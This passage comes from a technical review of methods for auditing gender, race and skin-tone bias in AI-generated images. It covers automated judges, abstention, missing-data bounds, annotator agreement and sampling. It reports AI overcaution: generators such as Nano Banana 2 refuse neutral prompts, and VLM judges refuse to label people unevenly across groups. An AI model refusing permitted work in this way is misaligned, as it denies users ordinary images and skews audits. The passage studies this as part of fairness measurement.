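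There is also evidence that the generators themselves change skin tone with context. Lu asked FLUX.1-dev for people with "pale skin" in various settings and had human annotators label the results. When the prompt mentioned snow or night, 33 of 40 images showed pale skin, compared with 16 of the other 160. A mention of poverty could plausibly have a similarly large effect on skin tone.

Mucher and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between an occupation's typical earnings and skin lightness. This doesn't contradict the income effect, because they looked only at people labelled Black in images from Flux Schnell, and their prompts named an occupation without mentioning income.

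### Separating the judge from the generator

An auditor could separate the two explanations by swapping faces between portraits. The auditor would take a high-income and a low-income portrait for the same occupation and paste each face into the other picture, keeping the pixels of the face unchanged. The judge would then label all four combinations:

| | High-income clothes and background | Low-income clothes and background |
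|---|---|---|
| **Face from the high-income portrait** | original | swapped |
| **Face from the low-income portrait** | swapped | original |

If the label changes when only the clothes and background change, the judge is responding to context. If it changes when only the face changes, the generator probably drew a different skin tone. Testing 100 faces would be enough to measure the average effect of a swap to within about 0.2 steps, if the effect varied between faces with a standard deviation of one step.

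*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) uses a similar design for another purpose, to test whether VLMs judge people differently by appearance. It changes the face in a photograph and keeps the scene fixed. It also crops the photographs more and more tightly to test whether the background matters. Cropping Maurya and colleagues' portraits in the same way would be an easy first check.

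Neither method removes cues within the face, such as wrinkles, dirt or a hairstyle. To test whether these affect the judge's labels, the auditor could lighten or darken the skin of a face by a known amount, change nothing else, and check whether the label changes equally for faces from high-income and low-income portraits. People who don't know the prompts should also label a sample of the cropped faces, because showing them the full portraits could reproduce the bias that Freeman and colleagues found.

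### White by label, darker by colour

Balestri's audit shows that a race label and a colour measurement can give different impressions of the same images. It used four prompts with no demographic or social detail: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 each produced 400 images per prompt, 3,200 in total.

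DeepFace, whose race labels did poorly in earlier tests, labelled 95.9% of the Gemini images and 96.9% of the GPT images as White. These shares are almost the same, but the pixel measurements differ clearly between the two generators.

| Prompt | GPT, average Monk tone | Gemini, average Monk tone |
|---|---|---|
| A human being | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| A person | 3.52 | 5.14 |
| An individual | 3.85 | 4.46 |
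| Someone | 3.42 | 4.49 |

Gemini's images are about one step darker on average. Balestri also matched the colours to the Fitzpatrick scale, where about 92% of the GPT images and 55% of the Gemini images fell into the two lightest types. Yet DeepFace labelled 38 of the GPT images and none of the Gemini images as Black.

These results are compatible because race labels and skin colours are different things. A race classifier uses face shape, hair and other features as well as skin, and must assign each face to one category. People whom viewers would call White can have pale or tanned skin, and some have darker skin than some people whom viewers would call Black. DeepFace may also have labelled some Latino or Middle Eastern faces as White, which would hide a difference between the generators.

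The colour difference could also come from lighting. Cook and colleagues photographed the same eight people with three cameras on the same day. The average lightness of the face in the image differed by about 23 units, roughly three Monk steps, between two of the cameras. Human ratings changed by the equivalent of only 5 or 6 units, apparently because people adjust for a photograph that is too bright or too dark. The 18.6-unit gap that Mucher and colleagues measured between generators for people labelled Black is smaller than the difference between those two cameras, and they warn that lighting and shadows can distort their measurements.

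Balestri's white balance should remove some of this error, but it relies on the brightest part of the background being white. If that part is a lamp or a sunset, the correction will shift the skin away from its proper colour. White balance also can't restore a face in shadow against a bright background.

Make-up is harder to correct because it covers the skin that the program measures. DeepFace labelled 94% of the people in Gemini's images as women, compared with 29% of those in GPT's. Balestri noticed that women often had blush or warm-toned make-up on their cheeks, which would make the measured colour redder and could move it towards a darker swatch. Human viewers might not see redder skin as darker. When Cook and colleagues had people rate their own skin, those with pinker skin chose slightly lighter tones than others with equally light skin.

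Balestri suggests that make-up partly explains why women measured darker than men across the audit. Balestri bases this on visual inspection, and the averages for GPT don't fit it well. GPT's images for the prompt "someone" were 72.5% women and had the lightest average skin tone, 3.42, while its images for "a human being" were 0.8% women and averaged 3.50. If make-up had a large effect on GPT's images, those for "someone" should have been darker. Most of the women in the audit came from Gemini, so the association between women and darker skin could largely reflect the difference between the two generators.

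An auditor could test the effect of make-up by measuring the forehead and the cheeks separately, since blush is mainly on the cheeks. The auditor could test the effect of lighting by brightening or tinting images by known amounts and checking how much the measured skin tone changes.

### Google and OpenAI in opposite order

The two audits rank Google's and OpenAI's generators in opposite orders. The averages below combine all the prompts in each audit.

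| | Maurya and colleagues | Balestri |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | GPT-5 mini with the Monk orbs | pixel colour and nearest Monk swatch |
| Prompts | occupation and family income | "a person" and similar |
| Google generator | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image: 3.65 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image: 4.56 |
| OpenAI generator | GPT-5 Image mini: 4.32 | GPT Image 1.5: 3.57 |

OpenAI's images are 0.7 steps darker in one audit and 1.0 step lighter in the other. The instruments may not be the cause, because the audits tested different OpenAI models and Google may have updated its generator between them. The prompts also differ in ways that affect skin tone. Half of Maurya and colleagues' prompts mention a low income, and some name jobs associated with particular regions, such as auto rickshaw driver, which produced some of the darkest portraits. The two rankings could both be right if GPT's images are light for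 "a person" and much darker for a rickshaw driver from a poor family.

Both teams have published their images, so another researcher could settle much of this without generating new ones. Running both instruments on both sets would show whether the instruments give different results for the same images. If they do, people would need to label a sample from each generator to show which instrument's results are closer to what viewers see.

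## Images without a clear face, and answers of "cannot tell"

A prompt for "a cleaner" can produce a crowd, an empty room or a person seen from behind. The auditor must then decide which pictures to label, and that choice can distort an audit more than wrong labels do.

The most detailed evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, whose error rates for CLIP were the basis for the invented judge. Their prompts, such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer", covered 40 professions, 30 personality traits, and ten each of activities, objects and places. The 6,000 images came from three open generators: Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. The two human labellers worked independently and had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed their disagreements and counted an image as unclear if they still couldn't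 agree.

| Generator | Men | Women | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 68.8% | 12.9% | 18.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 72.8% | 20.0% | 7.2% |
| Dreamlike | 48.9% | 39.2% | 12.0% |

About 12.5% of all the images were unclear. Some showed several people or nobody, and others showed a person whose face was hidden or blurred.

CLIP labels these images anyway, because it always picks the closer of two captions. SDXL's 2,000 images include 258 that clearly show women and 1,376 that clearly show men, so women make up 15.8% of the clear images. At CLIP's average error rates, its mistakes on clear images would raise that share only to 16.4%. If we assume, for illustration, that it also labelled half of the 366 unclear images as women, their share of all 2,000 images would be 22.5%.

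### Seven judges on the same images

Lyu and colleagues compared seven judges using the bias score described earlier, which averages the gap between men and women across prompts and runs from 0 (always balanced) to 1 (only one gender per prompt). CLIP-Prob follows Seshadri and colleagues in requiring a detectable face and a CLIP probability of at least 0.9. CLIP-Uncertain adds a caption for "a person with an uncertain gender". Face++ is a commercial service, and MiVOLO is a model trained to estimate age and gender. The percentages show how far each judge's score was from the score based on human labels.

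| Judge | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 | Dreamlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.752 | 0.730 | 0.631 |
| CLIP | 0.686 (−8.8%) | 0.701 (−4.0%) | 0.600 (−4.9%) |
| CLIP-Prob | 0.820 (+9.0%) | 0.794 (+8.8%) | 0.801 (+27.0%) |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 0.813 (+8.1%) | 0.764 (+4.7%) | 0.718 (+13.8%) |
| BLIP-2 | 0.796 (+5.9%) | 0.755 (+3.4%) | 0.662 (+4.9%) |
| Face++ | 0.768 (+2.1%) | no labels | 0.594 (−5.9%) |
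| MiVOLO | 0.759 (+0.9%) | 0.716 (−1.9%) | 0.613 (−2.9%) |
| FairFace | 0.763 (+1.5%) | 0.726 (−0.5%) | 0.596 (−5.5%) |

CLIP understated the bias of all three generators, most for SDXL, which had the most unclear images, and least for Stable Diffusion 3, which had the fewest. It also made Stable Diffusion 3 look more biased than SDXL, although SDXL was the most biased according to the human labels. CLIP-Prob wrongly ranked Dreamlike second instead of third.

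The next table separates the choice of images from the labelling. The accuracy figures cover only the clear images that each judge kept.

| Judge | Clear images kept | Unclear images removed | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 0% | 97.5% | 90.2% |
| CLIP-Prob | 19.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 94.3% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.2% | 45.1% | 96.5% | 37.4% |
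| BLIP-2 | 63.7% | 38.3% | 98.8% | 88.3% |
| Face++ | 97.9% | 71.2% | 98.1% | 77.1% |
| MiVOLO | 98.9% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 81.4% |
| FairFace | 98.4% | 71.6% | 98.7% | 88.3% |

CLIP-Prob has the highest overall accuracy, 98.2%, but the worst bias score for Dreamlike. It kept only about 1,000 of the 5,250 clear images, or roughly three per prompt for each generator, and chance inflates the bias score when there are so few images. Based on the published results for each prompt, perfectly labelling three random clear images per prompt would give bias scores of about 0.82 for SDXL, 0.80 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.75 for Dreamlike. The first two nearly match CLIP-Prob's scores, so the small sample could explain all of the error for those generators. For Dreamlike, it explains about two-thirds of the error. The rest could come from which images the cut-off removed, or from some prompts having only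 one or two images left.

BLIP-2 gave a gender for 64% of the clear images and 62% of the unclear ones, so its missing answers had almost nothing to do with how clear an image was. An auditor who treated a missing answer as "no visible gender" would be wrong most of the time, because there were far more clear images than unclear ones.

### How MiVOLO came close

MiVOLO mislabelled nearly one woman in five, yet its bias scores were within 3% of the human ones. These errors can cancel out across prompts, because labelling a woman as a man raises the score for a prompt that mostly produces men and lowers it for one that mostly produces women.

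A prompt that gives 16 men and 4 women should score 0.60, and so should one that gives 4 men and 16 women. At MiVOLO's error rates, the first would score about 0.66 and the second about 0.31. With five prompts of the first kind for each one of the second, these errors would nearly cancel, and the average would be 0.597. About three-quarters of the real combinations of prompt and generator also leaned towards men. MiVOLO labelled 85% of the unclear images too, which may have offset some of its other errors.

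The problem would be visible in both the share of women and the results for individual prompts. Women make up 44.5% of Dreamlike's clear images, but a judge with MiVOLO's error rates would report 36.9%. On a scale from −1 (only women) to 1 (only men), MiVOLO's average error per prompt was between 0.07 and 0.21, depending on the generator, and FairFace's was between 0.05 and 0.11.

### Filtering first, then labelling

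Lyu and colleagues built a better judge from existing tools. A face detector first removes images without a clear face. A second detector draws a box around each person, and the program drops the image if the second-largest box is more than half the size of the largest. The program then crops each remaining image to the main person, and CLIP labels the crop.

This judge, CLIP-Enhance, kept 97.5% of the clear images and removed 82.9% of the unclear ones. Its bias scores were 0.5% too high for SDXL, 1.2% too low for Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.5% too low for Dreamlike. Overall accuracy on clear images rose only from 95.5% to 97.1%, so most of the improvement probably came from the filtering. The results may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tested the new judge on the same 6,000 images they had used to find the old judges' faults.

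Filters can introduce bias if they detect some groups more easily than others. For LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues checked that their person detector worked about equally well across genders and races. They also discarded any person whose bounding box was less than 30 pixels on a side, because below that size the automatic gender labels no longer agreed reliably with human ones. Auditors of generated images could also choose their cut-offs by comparing automatic labels with human ones.

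### From CLIP to current VLMs

These error rates probably don't apply to current VLMs, which label clear faces better than BLIP-2 did and can answer "cannot tell" when the question allows it. But a VLM that has to choose between "male" and "female" will still label a faceless figure, as the experiment with obscured workers showed. Auditors therefore still have to choose which images to count, even if the VLM rarely mislabels a clear face.

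For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) generated 3,217,000 images with five generators, cropped the images to each person, and asked the VLM InternVL2 to choose between "female", "male" and "unclear/cannot tell". They dropped images with no person, with both men and women, or with nobody of recognisable gender. They also dropped a prompt for a given generator if fewer than 100 of its 200 images remained.

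| Type of prompt | Images kept |
|---|---|
| Occupations | 94% |
| Places | 76% |
| Objects | 64% |
| Activities | 62% |

Audits of occupations therefore lose few images this way, while an audit of everyday activities can lose more than a third. The dropped prompts also differ between generators. For objects, 395 of the 500 prompts remained for one version of the generator Flux and 466 for another, so the two averages cover partly different prompts. An auditor can avoid this by comparing the versions only on prompts that remain for both.

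InternVL2 gave the right gender for 228 of 229 photographs of a single person, which shows that it can label clear cases. The researchers also checked a sample of the 302,829 images it had labelled unclear. These showed people in shadow, tiny or blurred people, isolated body parts and infants, so "cannot tell" seems to have been a sensible answer. The opposite error, assigning a gender when nobody could tell, is harder to rule out, and the classifier that labelled LAION-400M sometimes made it.

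### When "cannot tell" is the right answer

A judge should abstain when people looking at the same image couldn't tell either. For some attributes, people can never tell from a face. *FairLens* (2026), a benchmark of questions about faces, treats "cannot tell" as the right answer to whether a person is a nurse or a doctor when the picture shows only a face. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, asked a GPT and a Gemini model whether people in generated portraits were gay or straight, and both consistently refused to say. Audits should not try to count sexual orientation from faces.

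Perceived gender is different, because people can usually see it in a clear portrait. A VLM's policy of refusing to label such portraits may be reasonable for photographs of real people, but it deprives the audit of labels that a viewer could have supplied. Auditors therefore need to check FairJudge's "unspecified" and similar answers against the images.

An answer of "cannot tell" also doesn't mean that the person is non-binary. When Girrbach and colleagues added "nonbinary" as a possible answer, InternVL2 chose it for 332 of about 5.7 million detected people. In a text-only study, *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), language models were significantly more likely to abstain when asked about non-binary people than about women or men. An auditor who merged "cannot tell" with "non-binary" would mostly be counting blurred figures and refusals.

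### Unlabelled images as missing data

Suppose a judge examines 1,000 images, labels 300 as women and 575 as men, and answers "cannot tell" for the other 125. Women make up 34.3% of the 875 labelled images. Reporting that figure for the generator assumes that the unlabelled images contain the same proportion of women, which statisticians call the missing at random assumption.

Without the assumption, the auditor can still calculate the lowest and highest possible shares of women. If all 125 unlabelled images show men, it is 300/1,000, or 30.0%. If they all show women, it is 425/1,000, or 42.5%.

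lowest share = women / all images

highest share = (women + unlabelled) / all images

The gap between these bounds always equals the proportion of unlabelled images, here 12.5 percentage points. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces the approach to a 1989 paper by Charles Manski and recommends it as a starting point because it assumes nothing about why data are missing. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that bounds of this kind are the narrowest the observed data allow without extra information or assumptions. The bounds don't account for errors in the 875 labels or for sampling error, both of which would widen the range.

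Although these bounds are wide, they show that the images contain fewer women than men, whatever the missing labels are. They are too wide to show whether the generator produces a smaller share of women than a workforce that is 40% women. A judge like CLIP-Prob, which left more than 80% of clear images unlabelled, would give bounds more than 80 percentage points apart, too wide to support almost any conclusion.

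If the auditor assumes that the judge is at most twice as likely to abstain on one gender as on the other, the range for the share of women narrows to 32.4–36.7%. The auditor should have evidence for that assumption, such as human labels for some of the unlabelled images.

These calculations assume that a viewer could tell whether each unlabelled image shows a woman or a man. If viewers can't tell either, the image has no hidden label to recover, and the auditor should report three shares: women, men and people whose gender isn't visible. If people looked at the 125 images and found 40 women, 60 men and 25 unclear figures, the shares would be 34.0% women, 63.5% men and 2.5% unclear.

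### Unequal abstention

The share among labelled images is wrong when the judge abstains more on one group. It depends on the labelling rate for each group, meaning the proportion of its images that receive any label:

share among labelled = (true share × women's rate) / (true share × women's rate + (1 − true share) × men's rate)

The images in the example could have shown 375 women and 625 men, and the judge could have labelled 80% of the women and 92% of the men, all correctly. The auditor would then report 34.3% women when the true share was 37.5%.

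The best measurements of this effect concern names. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, gave language models the names of nearly 20,000 voters in North Carolina whose race was on record. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right for 89.3% of the voters it labelled, the best result of any tool. But it left 75.0% of Black voters unlabelled, compared with 67.5% of White, 29.4% of Asian and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. Based on its labels, the sample would be 9.7% Black, but it was 25% Black.

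Most of that error came from the missing labels. Black people made up 27.8% of the voters in these four groups, but only 13.8% of those who received a label. Haiku's accuracy was also high partly because it skipped difficult names. On the voters that Haiku labelled, an older tool called pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time. When Pipal and colleagues filled in the missing labels with pyethnicity's answers, the Black share rose to 21.2%.

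Abstention can also be uneven within a group. Among Black voters, Haiku answered "Unknown" mainly for older people, while its outright refusals were for younger ones. In an image audit, a judge could similarly abstain more on older women than on younger ones. The auditor might then get the share of women right but their ages wrong.

*VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) asked six VLMs open-ended questions about people in generated images and reports refusal rates by race. Four models refused at most 2.2% of questions about any group. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of those about Asian people and 49.1% of those about Middle Eastern people.

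If Qwen2-VL had the same refusal rates when labelling race, a generator that showed equal numbers of Asian and Black people would appear to show 43% Asian and 57% Black. But those rates came from questions that weren't labelling tasks, each group had only ten pictures, and these models are now old. The gap persisted with real photographs, so it probably didn't come from a few odd pictures. Auditors should test their own judge for such gaps, since it may refuse almost no questions or a great many.

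The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of model. Pipal and colleagues tested Haiku on the names of 200 voters. With the original instruction, it labelled 50% of the names, and 80% of those labels were correct. When told that the results were for research, it labelled 82%, but only 61% of those labels were correct. When asked for "ethnic or cultural background" instead, it labelled only 1%. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoided refusals by asking questions that weren't about the person in the picture, but a demographic audit has to ask about the person.

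### Confidence cut-offs

Auditors can also create missing data by discarding labels below a confidence cut-off. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested how this affects different groups, using pictures of water birds and land birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. With CLIP and a similar model, a cut-off meant to keep 80% of images kept the worst-affected group at a rate 13 to 22 percentage points below the average. Changing only the background changed the models' confidence.

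When there are two captions, CLIP-Prob's probability ranks images in the same way as the confidence measure in that study. A woman in an engine room may be like a water bird in a forest, and CLIP-Prob's cut-off would then remove more of the women who contradict the stereotype. The bird experiment can't show that this happens with people. In a related case, Girrbach and colleagues accepted only confident race labels for LAION-400M, and the proportion of people labelled White went up.

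Sahoo and colleagues also tried a different confidence measure, based on how well the best caption fits on its own. It reduced the gap for birds to between 4 and 6 points but let through more errors. On a second set of pictures, covering 60 kinds of objects and animals, it again let through more errors, and for one model it didn't reduce the gap. Auditors therefore can't rely on a better confidence measure to make a cut-off fair.

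Faces can also drop out of an audit because of its label list. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* counts a classifier as abstaining when it chooses a category that the audit doesn't use. If an audit has no Latino category, for instance, a face that the classifier labels Latino would drop out, even though the classifier gave an answer.

### When the generator refuses

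Generators can also refuse requests. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, while GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3%. Nano Banana 2's rate was 44.0% for prompts about race and 19.0% for those about professions. The refused prompts included neutral ones, such as a request to show Persian people's "social and cultural outlook".

When a generator refuses a prompt, there is no image, so human labellers can't supply the missing label. Two generators with very different refusal rates also produce images for different sets of prompts. The auditor should compare them on the prompts that both accepted and report refusals separately, because refusals also affect users, such as someone who can't get a picture of Persian people.

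Repeating a refused request can produce an answer. Datta and colleagues asked OpenAI's image model for edits that made a face look like a member of a given group, and it sometimes carried out a request after refusing an identical one. Even after five tries, it refused between 17% and 30% of requests, depending on the set of faces. It refused more often for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black and White ones. If judges behave the same way, auditors who retry until they get an answer should record the number of tries, because some groups may need more than others.

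### What an audit should report

For every prompt and generator, an audit should report how many images it requested and how many it lost at each step, whether because the generator refused, the picture had no usable person, or the judge abstained. It should then give the share among labelled images, along with the lowest and highest possible shares. It should also include the exact question and list of answers, because both affect how often the judge abstains.

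Accuracy should also be reported with coverage, the share of images that receive a clear label. In their study of colours in generated objects, Yin and colleagues report that their automatic labels had 87% coverage and were 91.2% accurate on the clear cases, or 79.3% accurate when every other case counts as an error. CLIP-Prob's 98.2% accuracy would have looked much less impressive next to its coverage of 19%. Auditors should also compare two judges on images that both labelled, as Pipal and colleagues did with Haiku and pyethnicity.

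Coverage for each group is the most important of these figures and the hardest to get, because the judge's output doesn't show the group of anyone it left out. People have to label a random sample that includes images on which the judge abstained. In the example, a sample of 200 from the 1,000 images would contain about 25 of the 125 abstentions, which is enough to notice that most show women but too few to estimate the proportion precisely. The auditor can instead have people label all 125 and sample only from the rest.

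## Human annotators as the standard of comparison

An auditor needs labels from people to measure how often a judge errs. The right label for a generated face is the one that viewers would give, but an individual annotator can make a mistake or see a picture differently from most people. The standard of comparison is therefore a population of viewers, and the annotators are a sample of it.

*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) describes a common procedure. Three annotators watched each generated video and decided whether it showed a recognisable person. They then chose a perceived gender and race, or answered "Other" or "Can't answer", and the majority answer became the label. The paper acknowledges that these labels reflect the annotators' own assumptions.

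How much human annotators agree depends on the attribute. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) measured agreement on images from the web, and *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) measured it on generated images of five occupations. Girrbach and colleagues measured agreement on race in LAION-400M.

| Attribute | Source | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* | 0.89 |
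| Gender | *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* | 0.82 |
| Race | *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* | 0.74 |
| Race | Girrbach and colleagues | 0.65 |
| Skin tone, lighter or darker | *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* | 0.59 |
| Skin tone, six types | *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* | 0.24 |

An auditor can usually treat human annotators' labels as settled for gender, but less so for race, since Girrbach and colleagues' classifier agreed with annotators on race (0.64) about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

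### Annotators' own backgrounds

The clearest evidence that annotators' backgrounds affect their labels comes from skin tone. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* compared how five photographers in India and five in the United States labelled the same photographs on the Monk scale. The groups differed significantly on three images, for which the Indian photographers tended to choose tones 3 to 5 and the Americans 5 to 7. With so few people and dozens of images, chance could produce a couple of such differences, but the paper also found systematic differences between regions in a much larger pool of trained crowd workers. Profession mattered too, since in a pilot, dermatologists tried to judge the skin under people's clothes, while photographers judged what the picture showed.

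Raters' own race often has only a small effect on how they judge race in faces. *What's in a face?* found that raters who weren't Black judged faces to be less stereotypically Black than Black raters did. In *The Development of White-Asian Categorization*, Asian adults rated faces as slightly less Asian than White adults did, but the study had only 30 Asian raters, and including the raters' race explained less than 1% more of the variation in ratings.

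Annotator groups can differ more when the categories are finer. Thorup and Chang, in the *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts*, report that Asian participants identified the national origin of Asian faces better than chance, while White participants did not. A mostly White panel may therefore be a poor standard for telling East Asian from Southeast Asian faces, a distinction VLMs often get wrong.

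*Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) found evidence against such effects among workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two workers of the same race disagreed on skin tone about as much as two workers of different races did (0.870 against 0.857), and the workers' own gender made almost no difference to their gender labels. The skin tone result is weaker evidence than the gender result, because individual workers disagreed so much that a small difference between groups could go unnoticed.

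Some researchers try to prevent the problem. The annotators for *FACET* came from the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan, but pass rates in its training differed by country, so the regions were unevenly represented. *DebiasPI* (2025) gave annotators photographs of a male and a female public figure for each of nine races to limit the cross-race effect, people's greater difficulty with faces of other races. Reference photographs probably make labels more consistent, but they may do so by making everyone adopt the codebook's depiction of each group.

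### When annotators and judge share a skew

A diverse panel doesn't help if nearly everyone makes the same association. Regression results from Freeman and colleagues' two experiments on business and janitor clothing imply that janitor clothing made viewers more likely to categorise the most ambiguous face as Black, by about 4 percentage points in one experiment and about 6 in the other.

If clothing affects a VLM's labels in the same way as these viewers' labels, the two will agree, and comparing them can't reveal the effect. Whether this matters depends on what the audit measures. An audit of how viewers perceive people in the generated images should include the effect of clothing, because the generator drew the clothes as well as the face. An audit of whether the generator draws darker faces for poor people should exclude it by showing annotators only cropped faces.

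Annotators can agree closely because they share an assumption. *Skin Deep* found that annotators agreed more on skin tone when they saw portraits, and suggests that cues to the person's race or ethnicity may explain this. If so, the extra agreement is weak evidence that they judged skin tone well.

### Majority vote or the spread of answers

Suppose that in 150 of the 2,000 CEO images every viewer sees a woman, and in 1,750 every viewer sees a man. In the other 100, 40% of viewers see a woman. Averaging the individual answers gives a share of 9.5% women. A majority vote gives a figure that depends on how many annotators the auditor hires:

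| Annotators per image | Share of women by majority vote |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.3% |
| 15 | 8.6% |
| Very many | 7.5% |

With a large panel, a majority vote discards the answers of the 40% minority on every ambiguous image. An auditor who wants to know what viewers see should therefore keep the proportion of annotators who gave each answer. If two of three annotators label an image as a woman, the auditor can give that label a weight of two-thirds when calculating both the share of women and the judge's error rates.

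Majority vote is better at removing accidental errors. If three annotators each click the wrong answer on 2% of clear images, independently, the majority is wrong on only about 0.1%. Publishing each annotator's answers lets readers calculate the result both ways. The annotators in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* and those who labelled Lyu and colleagues' images talked through their disagreements instead. Discussion produces one label per image, but it is less transparent, and the more confident annotator may prevail.

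Dropping annotators who disagree with the rest is also risky. *IMPLICIT-Bench* excluded one of 13 raters, whose ratings correlated with the others' at about 0.3 on average. That person may have been careless, but the same rule could remove the only annotator with a different background. Test images with obvious answers can detect carelessness without penalising a different view.

The format of a question can distort annotators' answers. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate real differences in interpretation from mistakes and from the effect of having to choose one answer. Suppose 30% of viewers think only "woman" fits a picture, 20% think only "man" fits, and 50% think either fits. If 80% of this last group choose "man" when they have to pick one, the result is 60% "man", even though more viewers would accept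 "woman" (80%) than "man" (70%).

As a remedy, Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. When they tested five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments, the judge that looked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. The size of the loss may differ for gender, where most pictures are clear. A simpler remedy is to add an "unclear" option and tell annotators to use it whenever both labels seem reasonable. The judge should have the same options and instructions, or the comparison will count differences in the question as errors.

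### Why a high kappa doesn't validate an audit

The formula for Cohen's kappa is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The invented judge agrees with people on 96.3% of the CEO images. Random labels in the same proportions would agree on 80.6%, so its kappa is 0.81, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect. The judge still reports 11.7% women where people see 10%. Other judges could make the same number of errors, 74, with quite different results:

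| Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women | Kappa | Measured share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 0 | 0.75 | 6.3% |
| 37 | 37 | 0.79 | 10.0% |
| 20 | 54 | 0.81 | 11.7% |
| 0 | 74 | 0.82 | 13.7% |

The judge with the highest kappa overstates the share of women the most, while the judge that gets the share exactly right has a lower kappa. Kappa is therefore a poor basis for choosing a judge here. The two error counts are more useful because they show the direction of the error as well as its size.

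Pooling prompts hides errors in the same way. In the earlier example of nurses and engineers, the judge's errors produced a stereotype of 13.5 points where the generator had none, yet its kappa over both prompts combined would be 0.835.

In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked whether the labels on other models' outputs were valid, and their errors were concentrated among the invalid labels. The models unanimously recognised 58% of the valid labels but only 2% of the invalid ones, and all 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid ones. If most labels are valid, a checker like this can have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the invalid ones.

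Correlations with human ratings have similar limits. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, the two VLM judges' ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.76 and 0.78. Yet one judge ranked the stereotyped image and its opposite in the reverse order from people in 12 of the 100 cases, and the other did so in 16. When a neutral prompt asked for a person driving a golf cart at a resort, people rated the resulting image 4.25 out of 5 for racial stereotyping, while one judge rated it 0.

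### Too few women in a random sample

If people label 200 of the CEO images, chosen at random, about 20 will show women. If the judge labelled 18 of those 20 correctly, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 97%. If the 200 images were spread over ten prompts, each prompt would have about two images of women, far too few to show whether the judge's errors depend on the occupation.

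The 180 men give a more precise estimate of specificity. If the judge labels 175 of them correctly, the interval runs from about 94% to 99%. But because there are so many men, even this small uncertainty affects the audit more. Men mislabelled as women could add anywhere from 1.1 to 5.7 percentage points to the measured share of women, while correctly labelled women contribute between 7.0 and 9.7 points, a narrower range.

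Random sampling yields few or no cases from rare categories. The 100 random cases that people rated for *IMPLICIT-Bench* included two about nationality, one about sexual orientation and none about physical appearance.

An auditor can instead sample separately from the images that the judge labelled as women and those it labelled as men. With 100 from each, the invented judge would typically produce this result:

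| Judge's label | Images in the audit | Labelled by people | Women | Men | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 234 | 100 | 77 | 23 | 2.34 |
| Man | 1,766 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 17.66 |

Taken at face value, these numbers are badly misleading. The judge recognised 77 of 78 women and 99 of 122 men, for a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 81%. To undo the uneven sampling, the auditor has to multiply each image by the number of images it represents, which is the weight in the last column:

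sensitivity = (77 × 2.34) / (77 × 2.34 + 1 × 17.66) = 0.91

The same weights give a specificity of 0.97, so both estimates are now close to the true values. Kappa must be calculated with the same weights. Girrbach and colleagues used the classifier's labels to choose their 648 images, and they note that this made the annotators agree more than in other studies.

This design narrows the range for mislabelled men from 1.1–5.7 points of the measured share to 1.9–3.8. It doesn't narrow the range for sensitivity, because that estimate now depends on a single woman in the sample who represents about 18. With two such women in the sample, the estimate would have been 84%, and with none, 100%. The auditor should therefore take more than half of the sample from the images labelled as men. If a second judge has also labelled the images, the auditor can sample those on which the two judges disagree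 as a separate group.

### Edited portraits

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) had people check scores given by vision-language models. They gave three image editors 84 photographs of people and asked for edits such as showing the person as an executive or a cleaner. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini scored the 5,040 results from 1 to 5 on the success of the edit and on changes in skin tone, race, gender and age. Thirty paid workers then scored 1,000 edits on the same scales, with three workers per image. Half of those edits came from the original experiment and half from a test of prompts that described the person's features.

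The table gives average scores for the 500 original edits. For skin tone, 3 means no change and higher scores mean lighter skin.

| Editor | Edit success, VLMs | Edit success, people | Skin tone, VLMs | Skin tone, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
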